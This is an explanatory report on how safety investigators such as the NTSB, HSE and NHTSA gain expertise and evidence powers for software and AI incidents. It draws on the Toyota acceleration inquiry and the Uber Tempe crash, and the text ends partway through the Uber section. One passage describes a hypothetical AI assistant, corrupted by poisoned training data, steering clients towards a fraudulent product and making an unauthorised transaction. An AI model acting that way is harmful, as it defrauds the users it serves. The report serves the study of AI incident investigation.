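# Technical Competence and Evidence Powers in AI Accident Investigation

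## Who investigates accidents, and what changes when software is involved

Accident investigation is the official process of finding out how a death, injury or near miss happened. In the United States, Britain and the European Union, public bodies with general safety duties do most of this work, using methods they developed for machines with moving parts. They now also receive algorithmic incidents, which are events that caused or nearly caused harm and in which the behaviour of software, including machine-learned software, may have been a cause. Ordinary investigative skill may be enough for these cases. If not, investigators need outside experts or their own software staff. They also need the legal power to obtain evidence, because expertise is of little use without access to it.

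### Three kinds of body

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US government agency, is a safety investigator, which means it finds causes and recommends changes but does not punish anyone or decide who is liable. Under the NTSB's rules (2022), investigators establish the facts of an accident, and the Board determines one or more probable causes and issues recommendations to prevent a repeat. The proceedings have no opposing parties and are not held to determine rights, liability or blame. The U.S. Code bars anyone from using any part of a Board report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The Board cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, its staff track each recommendation and argue for it, but the Board cannot order a carmaker to recall a car.

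An enforcing regulator can order changes or recalls, or seek penalties. In Great Britain the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does this for risks that arise from work. HSE describes the law it enforces as "goal-setting", meaning that an organisation that creates a risk must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" but may choose how. Inspectors follow HSE's procedure *Investigation*, whose stated purpose is to find out what happened and why, and to take enforcement action where appropriate. They can serve a notice that stops a dangerous activity, and HSE's prosecutions led to more than 300 convictions in 2024/25.

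On American roads, the enforcing regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which mostly looks for defects across fleets of vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency weighs how often a possible defect occurs and how severe its effects could be. If it finds a trend, it may investigate whether the defect presents an unreasonable risk that could warrant a recall. It aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within eighteen.

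Product-safety authorities start from the product on sale. Each EU member state designates at least one market surveillance authority under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The authority checks whether products meet EU rules by reviewing documents and, where appropriate, testing samples in a laboratory. It can have an unsafe product withdrawn or recalled. One agency can hold two of these roles, as HSE does by also acting as a market surveillance authority.

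What an investigating body counts as enough evidence depends on its purpose. Suppose a car with partial driving automation, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road, runs into a stopped truck. The NTSB wants the fullest possible account of that collision, and it can name a probable cause without showing that anybody broke a rule. NHTSA wants to know about similar crashes and how many cars have the same system. If the vehicle were a warehouse truck, HSE would need proof of what the employer should have done and failed to do, and HSE's *Obtaining evidence using section 20 powers* warns inspectors that a court may exclude improperly obtained evidence. A market surveillance authority examining the same warehouse truck could work from the technical documentation and a sample, and could find the product non-compliant even if no one had been hurt.

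Evidence can be harder to get when the body that investigates an accident can also punish those responsible. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, argues that without the separation aviation keeps between airlines, regulators and investigators, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators to politicise them. Nobody has yet tested this analogy on AI incidents, but HSE's own guidance supports part of the argument. If a company commissions an engineer's report to decide whether to contest legal proceedings, the report is privileged and HSE cannot compel the company to produce it. A report written simply because there had been an incident is not privileged. Losing access to the engineer's report hurts an investigation more when only the company's engineers understand the machine.

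### What a general inspector already does well

An HSE inspector investigating an accident can enter the premises, order people to leave the area undisturbed, photograph and measure it, take away and dismantle a machine that appears to have caused danger, copy documents, and require anyone with relevant information to answer questions. NTSB investigators have similar powers. They can also issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce, and the NTSB alone decides how and when anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it. After an air accident, the aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, recordings and maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody.

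Accident investigators work backwards from the event to its causes. HSE teaches its inspectors to separate immediate from underlying causes using the example of a vehicle that hits a pipe and fractures it. The impact is the immediate cause. The underlying causes may include poor driver training, overdue maintenance, or a designer who didn't recognise the hazard in the pipe's location. Inspectors can usually identify such causes from interviews, training files, maintenance logs and site drawings, which they can understand without any knowledge of computing.

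If the vehicle drives itself, investigators still have to ask about maintenance, the route of the pipe, and the decision to let a driverless vehicle run past it. They only need to examine the software's behaviour instead of the driver's competence, so a large part of an algorithmic incident is, in this sense, an ordinary accident.

### What software changes

Software makes accidents harder to investigate because it leaves no broken part, such as a fractured bracket, for a metallurgist to examine. A program that contributed to a death may be identical to the one that ran without trouble the day before, and it may have done exactly what its designers specified. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". In her view, the program usually meets its specification,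 but the specification is wrong. If she is right, investigators should spend less time hunting for bugs and more on the specification and the hazard analysis behind it, which a good general inspector can learn to read. However, this is an experienced engineer's generalisation, and it fits machine-learned software less well because developers specify much of what that software should do by example.

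Investigators may also be unable to reach the records. The data a car sends to its manufacturer over the mobile network, known as telematics, is on the manufacturer's computers, and an AI model that a business rents usually runs on the provider's. HSE's guidance on computers is suited to office files. Under it, inspectors should ask the dutyholder to print out the information they want and to say whether, as far as the dutyholder knows, the computer is working properly. In harder cases, such as a falsely dated entry, inspectors may bring a computer expert, who can copy the hard drive in exceptional circumstances. HSE reasons that the evidence is generally the information held in the computer, not the computer itself. This is true of a training record, but when the program may have caused the accident, the program is also evidence, and a printout will not capture how it behaves.

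A provider can also change or retire a model after an accident without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that an outside investigator then usually cannot verify that the model under examination is the one that did the harm. They want providers to supply "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an observed behaviour to the exact version, settings and retrieved material that produced it, and they treat this as a capability the field still lacks. With the right version, investigators can try replay, which means running the recorded inputs through the software again to see whether it behaves as it did in the incident. This can fail because a language model that chooses its words partly at random may behave differently the second time. Some evidence also disappears within a single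 request unless someone had arranged to record it.

A programmer can find the line of code that makes a conventional program stop a machine when a sensor reading falls below a set threshold, but behaviour produced by machine learning has no such line. Developers supply examples, and an automatic process adjusts a very large set of numerical weights until the outputs fit them. Reading those weights would not tell an investigator why the vehicle failed to avoid the pipe. Specialists instead vary the inputs and watch the outputs, trace the influence of particular training examples, or probe the model's internal activity. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat results from the internal methods as indicators rather than automatic proof of cause, because in large models these techniques are often approximate and the findings are difficult for others to reproduce.

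### Three questions, and the knowledge each calls for

Most accounts of an algorithmic incident mix three questions that different people need to answer: what the system did, why it did it, and whether the developer managed the risk properly.

Investigators rely on records to find out what the system did. A data analyst or digital forensic examiner has to extract the data, decode it, align the clocks of several devices and notice what is missing, but even an expert cannot recover logs that nobody kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which covers AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps, lists what investigators are likely to need: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used.

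To explain why a system acted as it did, an investigator needs software engineers and, for learned components, people who have trained and tested such models. Corrupted training data, a misleading input, an altered reference document and an unannounced change of model may all produce the same bad action, so observing the action may not be enough to identify the cause.

Whether the developer managed the risk properly is much closer to an inspector's usual work. Inspectors ask who identified the hazard, who signed off the tests, and what the company did about earlier complaints. They can sometimes settle the matter without knowing why the software behaved as it did. If an employer let a driverless truck run beside an unprotected pipe and never considered a barrier, that failing is clear whatever happened inside the software. Finding a standard to judge against is harder. HSE tells its inspectors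 that under goal-setting law they must identify the standards against which to measure the dutyholder, but it is still working with standards bodies to support benchmarks for how AI interacts with machinery. Until those benchmarks are in place, someone who knows what adequate testing looks like has to judge whether a developer's testing was adequate.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, asked transport associations and technology developers what skills are needed to oversee automated vehicles, trains and aircraft. According to GAO's *Automated Technologies* (2020), they named regulatory expertise, engineering, data analysis and cybersecurity, and expected a growing need to understand software code. The Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, surveyed staff in related positions in 2016 and 2020 but left out those in data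 analysis and cybersecurity. In January 2026 it told GAO that it had still not assessed the skill gaps in the key positions.

### How much of the system an investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by the access investigators have, and illustrate this with a hypothetical case that three parties investigate. A financial advisory firm deploys an AI assistant that is built on another company's model and can carry out transactions. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers a transaction nobody authorised.

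| Access | What the investigator holds | Who holds it in the example | What that party can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's internals and its training data | The company that provides the model | With high confidence, that poisoned training examples led to the steering |
| Grey-box | Logs and deployment records, such as prompts, stored documents and tool use, but not the model's internals | The advisory firm | With medium confidence, that a suspect stored document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured |
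| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | An outside regulator | With low confidence, that the harmful behaviour was systematic; the cause stays open |

The paper does not test its scheme on a body of real investigations, and it says that real access is often patchier than the three labels suggest. The pattern is still worrying for public bodies, because the party with a duty to the public starts with the least access. But access in this scheme depends on what an investigator has obtained, not on who the investigator is, so a regulator with a strong enough legal demand, such as an NTSB subpoena, can move up the table. The European Union requires member states to give their market surveillance authorities the power to demand access to embedded software, so far as they need it to assess whether a product complies, and the power to buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them.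 How much these powers help depends on the staff, since model weights are of little use to an office where nobody can run them.

### Three ways to staff the work

The simplest arrangement is to leave the case to a generalist inspector, who secures the scene, reads the records, and relies on the developer to explain how the software works. This may work well when the accident was caused by failures in training, supervision or site layout, but when the cause is in the software, the inspector has no independent way to check the developer's explanation.

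Borrowed expertise is technical help that an investigator gets for one case from another agency, a contractor, a university or the manufacturer. The NTSB does this routinely through its party system, which brings technical staff from the organisations involved into the inquiry. The European Commission can designate testing facilities that examine products at an authority's request. Borrowing gives the investigator specialist knowledge without having to employ specialists permanently, but the expert may arrive after the logs are gone, may have a stake in the findings, and takes the knowledge away when the case closes.

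Some bodies, such as HSE, keep specialists on staff. A general inspector leads "in the vast majority of investigations", but HSE accepts that in many technical cases it may be more efficient for a specialist to direct the technical side. HSE also notes that a specialist who becomes directly involved in an investigation is unlikely to serve later as the independent expert in court, so a contested software case could require two people with the same rare knowledge.

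A specialist unit in the full sense is a permanent team hired for its knowledge of software, data or AI. NHTSA's Advanced and Emerging Technologies Division works on cases that call for such knowledge. In September 2025 it wrote to Tesla, which had reported numerous crashes to the agency several months or more after they happened. In the letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the division demanded, among other things, a dated list of interruptions to the company's telematics since August 2021 and a description of every change to the systems that automatically search its data for reportable crashes. It also asked about crashes that customers had claimed and Tesla had not reported, including the version of the firmware, the software built into the car, at the time of each crash. Failure to answer fully could cost Tesla up to $27,874 per violation per day. A generalist at NHTSA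 could have invoked the same statutory penalty, but to ask these questions they would have had to know that a car's software can differ from one week to the next and that a fault in the data link can keep a crash out of the manufacturer's records.

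## Toyota's unintended acceleration: a regulator borrows NASA's engineers

For ten years, drivers had told NHTSA that their Toyotas sped up on their own, and in 2010 members of Congress wanted to know whether the cars' electronics were responsible. NHTSA had no division like the one that later questioned Tesla, so it borrowed a team of engineers from NASA. Toyota let the team read its source code, but the engineers still could not rule out the software as a cause.

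### A decade of complaints

In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. From the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the Camry's cable with sensors that measured the pedal's position, a computer that read the sensors, and a motor that moved the throttle. According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), such a system may have fewer mechanical failures but can also fail in ways that a mechanical one cannot.

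Henry Waxman, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2010), counted about 2,600 complaints of sudden acceleration in Toyotas between January 2000 and January 2010. He also cited a chart that NHTSA had sent to Toyota in 2004, which showed the rate of "vehicle speed" complaints in Camrys rising by 400% after Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. NASA's engineers later found no such rise across Toyota's range. Some models had slightly more complaints after the change and others slightly fewer, and complaints rose when the subject was in the news.

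NHTSA investigated the electronic throttle only once in those years. It opened the inquiry in March 2004, citing 37 complaints. Within three weeks the lead investigator, Scott Yon, had excluded 27 of them by narrowing the definition of the defect to leave out long episodes in which drivers said the brakes had not worked. One such driver had crossed three lanes of an interstate in a 2003 Camry with his foot on the brake, hit the concrete median, and stopped the car only by turning off the ignition. In May Yon told Toyota by e-mail that he was "not very knowledgeable" about the system. NHTSA hired no outside expert. It watched Toyota demonstrate the safety features and closed the case in July because it had not identified a defect trend.

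The agency left those complaints out because, its staff told the committee, no single defect would open the throttle and disable the brakes at the same moment, so the driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, part of a study that NHTSA commissioned, traces this reasoning to the 1980s, when government engineers could find no way for brakes to fail completely and then recover without any sign of damage. The electronic throttle did not weaken that argument, because the brakes were still independent of it. But the same engineers had dismissed mechanical throttle faults because an inspector would find the evidence afterwards, and a software fault may leave none.

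Ordinary inspection did uncover two dangerous defects. In 2007 NHTSA's analysts noticed complaints about long, high-speed episodes, interviewed the drivers, inspected their cars, and found that loose rubber floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal. Four people died near San Diego in August 2009 when a mat made for a different model trapped the pedal of their Lexus, a Toyota brand. Toyota then found that friction in a faulty part could make some pedals stick. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2019) reports that Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles for the two defects and paid $48.8 million in penalties over the timing of its recalls.

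Many of the complaints came from owners whose cars neither recall covered, which is why the electronics remained under suspicion.

### The dispute over NHTSA's engineers

On 22 February 2010, the day before a hearing, Waxman wrote to Ray LaHood, the Secretary of Transportation. He reported that NHTSA officials had told his staff four days earlier that the agency employed no electrical or software engineers but could bring them in under contract. Waxman pointed out that it had not done so in 2004.

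LaHood disputed this under oath. He said NHTSA had 125 engineers, some of them electrical engineers, and called the idea that the agency lacked the experts "not quite accurate" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Response by Toyota and NHTSA to Incidents of Sudden Unintended Acceleration*, 2010, preliminary transcript). Bart Stupak, who was chairing, replied that NHTSA's own staff had spoken only of engineers who had taken some classes. He asked whether any of the electrical engineers worked in the Office of Defects Investigation, and LaHood answered that the office could draw on them. Schweinsberg (2010), in *DOT’s LaHood Grilled by Congress on NHTSA Abilities, Toyota*, reported a similar exchange before another committee the next day, when LaHood said NHTSA had enough experts to analyse vehicle software.

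Both accounts could be partly right, since NHTSA may have had electrical engineers who never worked on defects. But LaHood did not claim in these exchanges to have any software engineers. If the agency had suitable experts in 2004, there is no sign in its records that Yon's team consulted them.

NHTSA also had trouble getting evidence. An event data recorder stores speed, braking and similar values from the seconds around a crash. The agency held 7,600 files of this data from the three Detroit carmakers, whose recorders anyone could read with a commercial tool. Toyota's recorders needed a different tool, and Jim Lentz, the head of its US sales company, testified that the country had only one, which he believed was still a prototype. Stupak said that NHTSA investigators had taken the recorder from a crashed Camry in Auburn, New York, the previous November. He asked what they had done with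 it if they could not read it, and LaHood did not know.

David Gilbert, who taught at Southern Illinois University, had meanwhile done some of the testing that Congress thought NHTSA should have done. He short-circuited the wiring of a Toyota accelerator pedal and made the engine race without the car's computer recording a fault. Toyota's consultants reproduced the effect, although Lentz doubted it could happen on the road. Gilbert said he had sent his results to NHTSA and received a form e-mail thanking him for getting in touch.

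### How NASA searched for a fault

In March 2010 NHTSA commissioned two studies, one from NASA on Toyota's electronics and one from the National Academies covering the whole industry. The Department of Transportation expected them to cost about $3 million together, including the cars it would buy for testing. NASA listed 33 engineers and scientists on its team, nine of whom had job titles in software or computing. Others specialised in electronics, radio interference, component failure and driver behaviour.

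The team started with the complaints. NHTSA had received 426,911 about all makes since 2000. Experts classed 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those concerned Toyotas. Nobody could find a car that reproduced the problem on demand, which would have been the best evidence, so the team worked from the design and looked for any way the system could open the throttle wide without recording a fault code. It concentrated on the 2005 Camry, whose parts were much like those of earlier and later models.

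The engineers identified two possible causes. Two electrical faults in the pedal sensors might together produce the same signal as a driver pressing the accelerator. Alternatively, the main processor might open the throttle by itself while appearing to work normally, so that the second processor checking it would not detect the fault.

To investigate the processor, the software specialists examined more than 280,000 lines of code. They used several methods because each detects different mistakes:

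- **Static analysis** examines code without running it. The team ran three such tools, which look for errors such as using a value before anything has set it. Toyota had written the code to its own standard, so the engineers also needed special tools and manual inspection.
- **Model checking** tries every possible order of events in a simplified model of the program, including rare combinations that ordinary tests miss. Gerard Holzmann, a member of the team, had developed Spin, the tool they used. It turned up several potential problems, but all of them required unrealistic delays and none would have caused unintended acceleration.
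- **Simulation** reproduced the pedal, throttle, idle and cruise-control functions in a mathematical model. The engineers checked parts of the model against Toyota's code and used it to choose tests for real cars.
- **Timing analysis** estimates the longest time that a piece of code could take, to see whether the computer might fall behind. The functions the team managed to analyse needed less than a tenth of the time available to them.

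The hardware specialists tested six cars that NHTSA had bought from owners who had complained. They exposed the cars to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with the roughly 30 that certification typically requires. Engines slowed or stalled, and one car's engine computer failed, but no throttle opened. The engineers did make an engine race by feeding a strong signal directly into two pedal wires that they had separated from the rest of the harness. They judged that this would not happen in normal use.

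They also found a fault in a pedal from another owner's car. A tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that can grow from a tin surface, had connected the pedal's two sensor signals. With this fault, the throttle could jump to 15 degrees under certain conditions without the computer recording it, although the throttle closed when the driver released the pedal. A large opening that the driver had not asked for would have required a second, very specific fault. The engineers reasoned that if such faults were common, many would have left fault codes, but Toyota's warranty data showed no such pattern.

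### Working in Toyota's offices

The software study ran from mid-April to mid-August 2010. According to NASA's software appendix, the team worked in a Toyota building in Torrance, California, and later also in Toyota-controlled offices at a law firm in San Jose. The team agreed not to remove any source code or design documents, and it worked on computers that Toyota supplied. NASA encrypted its own tools and intermediate results.

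Work began within a week of the initial proposal, and Toyota cooperated closely. It held four meetings a day with the team, sent the day's questions to Japan each evening for engineers there to work on overnight, and flew in specialists for a week or two at a time. An inspector with a subpoena might have obtained the same files, many of them in Japanese, but not necessarily this much help in understanding them.

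The drawback was that NASA sometimes had to rely on Toyota's word. Toyota treated its processor's exact design as a trade secret, so the timing tool had to use a similar chip, and its estimates could be off by up to 20%. When the tool could not determine how many times a loop would repeat, Toyota's engineers supplied the number.

The analysis was weakest on recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Each call takes up space in the stack, a small area of working memory, and if the stack overflows it can overwrite other data. A tool Toyota used put the maximum stack size at 1,688 bytes but could not account for recursion, so the company allowed 4,096 bytes to be safe. Toyota argued that an overflow would probably have reset the computer, and that it had seen no resets in testing. NASA's engineers traced one case of recursion by hand and left others unanalysed.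 They also started late on a version of the whole program to run on their own test system, and had only intermediate results when the study ended.

### The finding and its limits

NASA found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself, and concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had described. The engineers added that failing to find proof that the electronics had caused unintended acceleration "does not mean it could not occur". They considered it unrealistic to try to prove that such a complex system could never fail. They also noted that no method existed to capture what the software had been doing before an incident, so even a perfect analysis of the code could not have shown what happened in a particular car.

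LaHood dropped these qualifications when he announced the results in February 2011. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," he said.

The best evidence for his position came from NHTSA's crash investigations. In 2010 the agency examined 58 crashes of Camrys with electronic throttles, selecting crashes for which it expected to find recorder data. It set aside six for lack of usable data and twelve that did not look like unintended acceleration. A floor mat had trapped the pedal in one of the remaining 40, and investigators attributed the other 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. The recorders showed no braking in 29 of these crashes, and in six more braking began only in the last second or at impact.

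This was fairly ordinary investigative work once NHTSA could read the recorders, and it bore more directly on real crashes than anything in the code. But NASA did not study how reliable the recorder data were, and the recorder in the 2005 Camry, whose software the team had studied most closely, stored nothing from before a crash.

### Two official reviews

In October 2011, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who audits the department's agencies, reported that NHTSA had followed its established procedures in investigating unintended acceleration. He did not question its conclusions about causes. NHTSA had opened 24 such investigations across the industry between 2002 and 2010, which led to 15 recalls. He recommended that the agency document its work better, meet deadlines, and set up a systematic way of getting outside help. NHTSA had told Congress that it could always hire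 experts under contract, but the last recommendation suggests that it had no reliable way of deciding when to do so.

The National Academies published their full study in 2012. Its expert committee concluded that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation of Toyota's electronic throttle, based on the complaints, the crash recorders and NASA's work. But the committee found it troubling that the agency could not answer questions about electronics convincingly and had needed so much help from NASA.

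According to the National Academies, NHTSA must show a substantial number of failures, actual or likely, as well as an unreasonable risk, and it does not see its role as proving that a system is safe. This legal standard explains why investigators looked for patterns in complaints and warranty claims before looking at code. But a rare software fault that leaves no trace might never produce a pattern they could recognise.

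The committee was also uneasy about the software. NASA had found that the program's tasks shared one large memory space, with nothing to stop one task from changing another's data. This ruled out some automated checks, so the engineers had to do slower work by hand.

### The code review in *Bookout v. Toyota*

A lawsuit gave other experts more time with the same software. In September 2007, a 2005 Camry sped off a highway exit in Oklahoma and crashed, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial in October 2013, Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. The plaintiffs called Michael Barr, a consultant on embedded software, the kind built into machines. He and his colleagues had studied Toyota's source code for well over a year, compared with NASA's four months. Barr's team worked in a guarded room and could not take paper in or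 out.

Barr's testimony addressed some questions NASA had left open. Toyota put the program's maximum stack use at 41%, while Barr put it at 94% before counting the recursion. He also testified that the 2005 Camry's main processor lacked memory that detects and corrects errors, which NASA had listed among the car's safeguards. In his view, a stack overflow or even a single altered bit could stop one of the program's tasks. The plaintiffs' experts had deliberately stopped tasks in test cars and found that losing one could leave the throttle open and disable some of the checks meant to catch the problem.

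The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, so no appeals court reviewed the evidence.

Whether this fault has ever caused a crash is still disputed. Barr could not identify which error had occurred in Bookout's car, because the computer's memory is lost when the power goes off. A civil jury needed only to find his explanation more likely than not. Toyota maintained that nobody had reproduced unintended acceleration under real driving conditions, and NHTSA never withdrew its conclusion. Barr was also working for one side, and other engineers cannot check his full report, of about 800 pages, because it is confidential.

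His evidence is more damaging to NASA's review than to NHTSA's crash investigations. If he was right about the stack and the memory, NASA had relied on wrong information about two of the car's protections. But finding a weakness in the code does not establish how often it causes a malfunction, and in most of the crashes for which NHTSA had recorder data, the driver had not touched the brake.

### What NHTSA got from borrowing

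NASA delivered its report about ten months after NHTSA asked for help, which is quick for a defect investigation and only slightly longer than the eight months NHTSA now allows itself for a preliminary evaluation. The longer delay came before the request. An office needs some expertise of its own to recognise when it needs more, and NHTSA's lead investigator in 2004 admitted that he did not know the system well. The agency still did not bring in anyone who did.

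Toyota neither chose nor paid the members of the NASA team, but the team depended on Toyota for computers, translations and many of the facts. The plaintiffs' experts had more time and a strong incentive to doubt what Toyota told them, but their client needed them to find a fault. A permanent team at NHTSA would not have had a client or a deadline of a few months, although it would still have needed Toyota's code.

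Two groups of capable engineers examined the same program and reached different views of its safety, but secrecy kept outsiders from settling the disagreement. Although NASA published a long account of its methods, with some function names disguised to protect Toyota's intellectual property, nobody could repeat the analysis without Toyota's permission. The public heard Barr's conclusions in court but could not read the report behind them.

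NHTSA kept the published findings but little else of what the software team had learned. The code stayed with Toyota, the specialists went back to their own laboratories, and nobody on the agency's staff had spent those months in Torrance learning how an electronic throttle works. The National Academies committee thought it unrealistic for NHTSA to employ experts in every branch of automotive electronics, and recommended a standing panel of outside advisers. LaHood had told Congress that the President's budget included 66 new posts for the agency, but when a member asked whether they would go to electronics, he said only that he would put people where they were needed. NHTSA later hired its own software specialists.

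## The Uber test-car death in Tempe: the NTSB examines a machine-learned system

NHTSA brought in NASA's engineers only after Congress began asking questions. The NTSB routinely borrows outside engineers, often from the companies whose products were involved, and in 2018 it did so for a car driven by machine-learned software. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo sport utility vehicle hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber, the ride-hailing company, was using the Volvo to test an automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task within set conditions. The system was still under development, so an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed.

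The NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out the software's last decisions. Investigators never fully explained why the software had failed to recognise a pedestrian.

### How the party system works

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency manages this partly by naming other organisations as parties to an investigation. A party must be able to provide people who have technical knowledge the investigation needs. The law makes the Federal Aviation Administration a party to every aviation case, but the NTSB chooses the others. The NTSB (2024) acknowledges that parties supply expertise it may not have.

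An NTSB employee chairs each group of investigators, and the parties' engineers work under NTSB direction. The chairman writes a factual report, the parties in the group check it for accuracy, and the NTSB puts it in a public file called the docket. The parties take no part in the analysis that follows. They may propose findings, a probable cause and recommendations, which also go into the docket, but they cannot speak to the Board when it meets in public to decide.

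Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a party cannot send a lawyer or anyone who represents claimants or insurers, and where practicable it should not send anyone directly involved in the accident. The party also cannot publish what it learns before the NTSB does. In the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, each representative acknowledges that the employer may lose its place because of conduct harmful to the investigation.

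A company that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must tell the NTSB and hand over the findings. The NTSB may publish a company's trade secrets if it needs them to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause, but it must first give the company at least ten days' notice.

If a company refuses to cooperate, the NTSB can use its subpoena power, which extends to personal electronic devices. But a subpoena is better for getting files than explanations, and the main argument for the party system is that the people who built a machine can explain it fastest. They can also fix it without waiting for a final report. The no-blame rule makes cooperation less risky for them, although the facts they help establish may still help someone who sues.

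Critics object that the NTSB relies on the firms it is investigating. Salon (1999) complained that those with the most to lose financially from a crash were helping to determine its cause. Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, was concerned enough about conflicts of interest to commission a study from RAND, a research institute. The study, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that the system worked well in most circumstances, but that its inherent conflicts could jeopardise an investigation's integrity or appear to. It also warned that poor training and equipment threatened the NTSB's ability to lead investigations. Training matters because staff who do not understand a manufacturer's engineers cannot supervise them properly.

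The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that some experts wanted the NTSB to rely more on government laboratories and universities. Researchers at these institutions may be more willing to doubt a company, but they still need its help to understand the software, as NASA's engineers did with Toyota.

### What the software did

The parties to the Tempe investigation were Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. Ensar Becic of the NTSB chaired the group that studied the driving system. Its other members were Noah Zych, chief of staff of the Uber division, and Jan Ivarsson, a senior technical adviser at Volvo.

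Uber gave the NTSB data from the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads. When investigators asked to see the events leading up to the crash, Uber also provided a playback of the sensor data. The investigators then built a timeline, which appears in their factual report (the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*) and, in slightly more detail, in the final report.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path | Car's response |
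|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | None, and not in the car's path | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, from lidar | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
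| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back its braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The car was also slowing slightly in the last few seconds, but only because its route included a right turn ahead.

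The changing labels mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a goal typical of its category. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. When the label changed, the software discarded the woman's past positions and treated her as a new object, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It gave unknown objects no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were.

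Uber had not designed the system to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it had kept labelling them a pedestrian, and it never labelled the woman as one.

When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late for gentle braking to prevent the collision. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the braking limit, so it could not do so before impact.

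Uber had also programmed a one-second delay, which it called action suppression, to give the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, and to give the operator a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it wanted to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the permitted braking could not prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

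The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritize one set of commands over another. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

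Volvo had an obvious interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove the same model on a closed course towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Outside tests like this are a good answer to worries about the party system because they do not require access to anyone's code.

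### What the operator was doing

The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators recorded unusual events. But video from before the drive showed her placing a phone at the bottom of the centre console, and the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. Her streaming account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. NTSB staff timed her glances and found that she had looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked there 23 times in the almost three minutes before the crash.

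Investigators then had to decide whether an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. When they visited the road at the same time of night, they could see much better than the car's video implied. In the video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Four days after the crash, Tempe police drove the same car slowly towards an officer holding a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding.

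### How well investigators could check the evidence

| What investigators established | Evidence | Who obtained or examined it | Check from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software's labels, predictions and braking delay | Driving system's data | Uber supplied it; the NTSB built the timeline | None from outside Uber |
| The car's speed and movement | Driving system's data and Volvo's control modules | Uber supplied the first; the NTSB examined both | The two sets agreed |
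| Where the operator was looking | Inward-facing camera that Uber had installed | The NTSB timed her glances | Steering data matched her late reaction |
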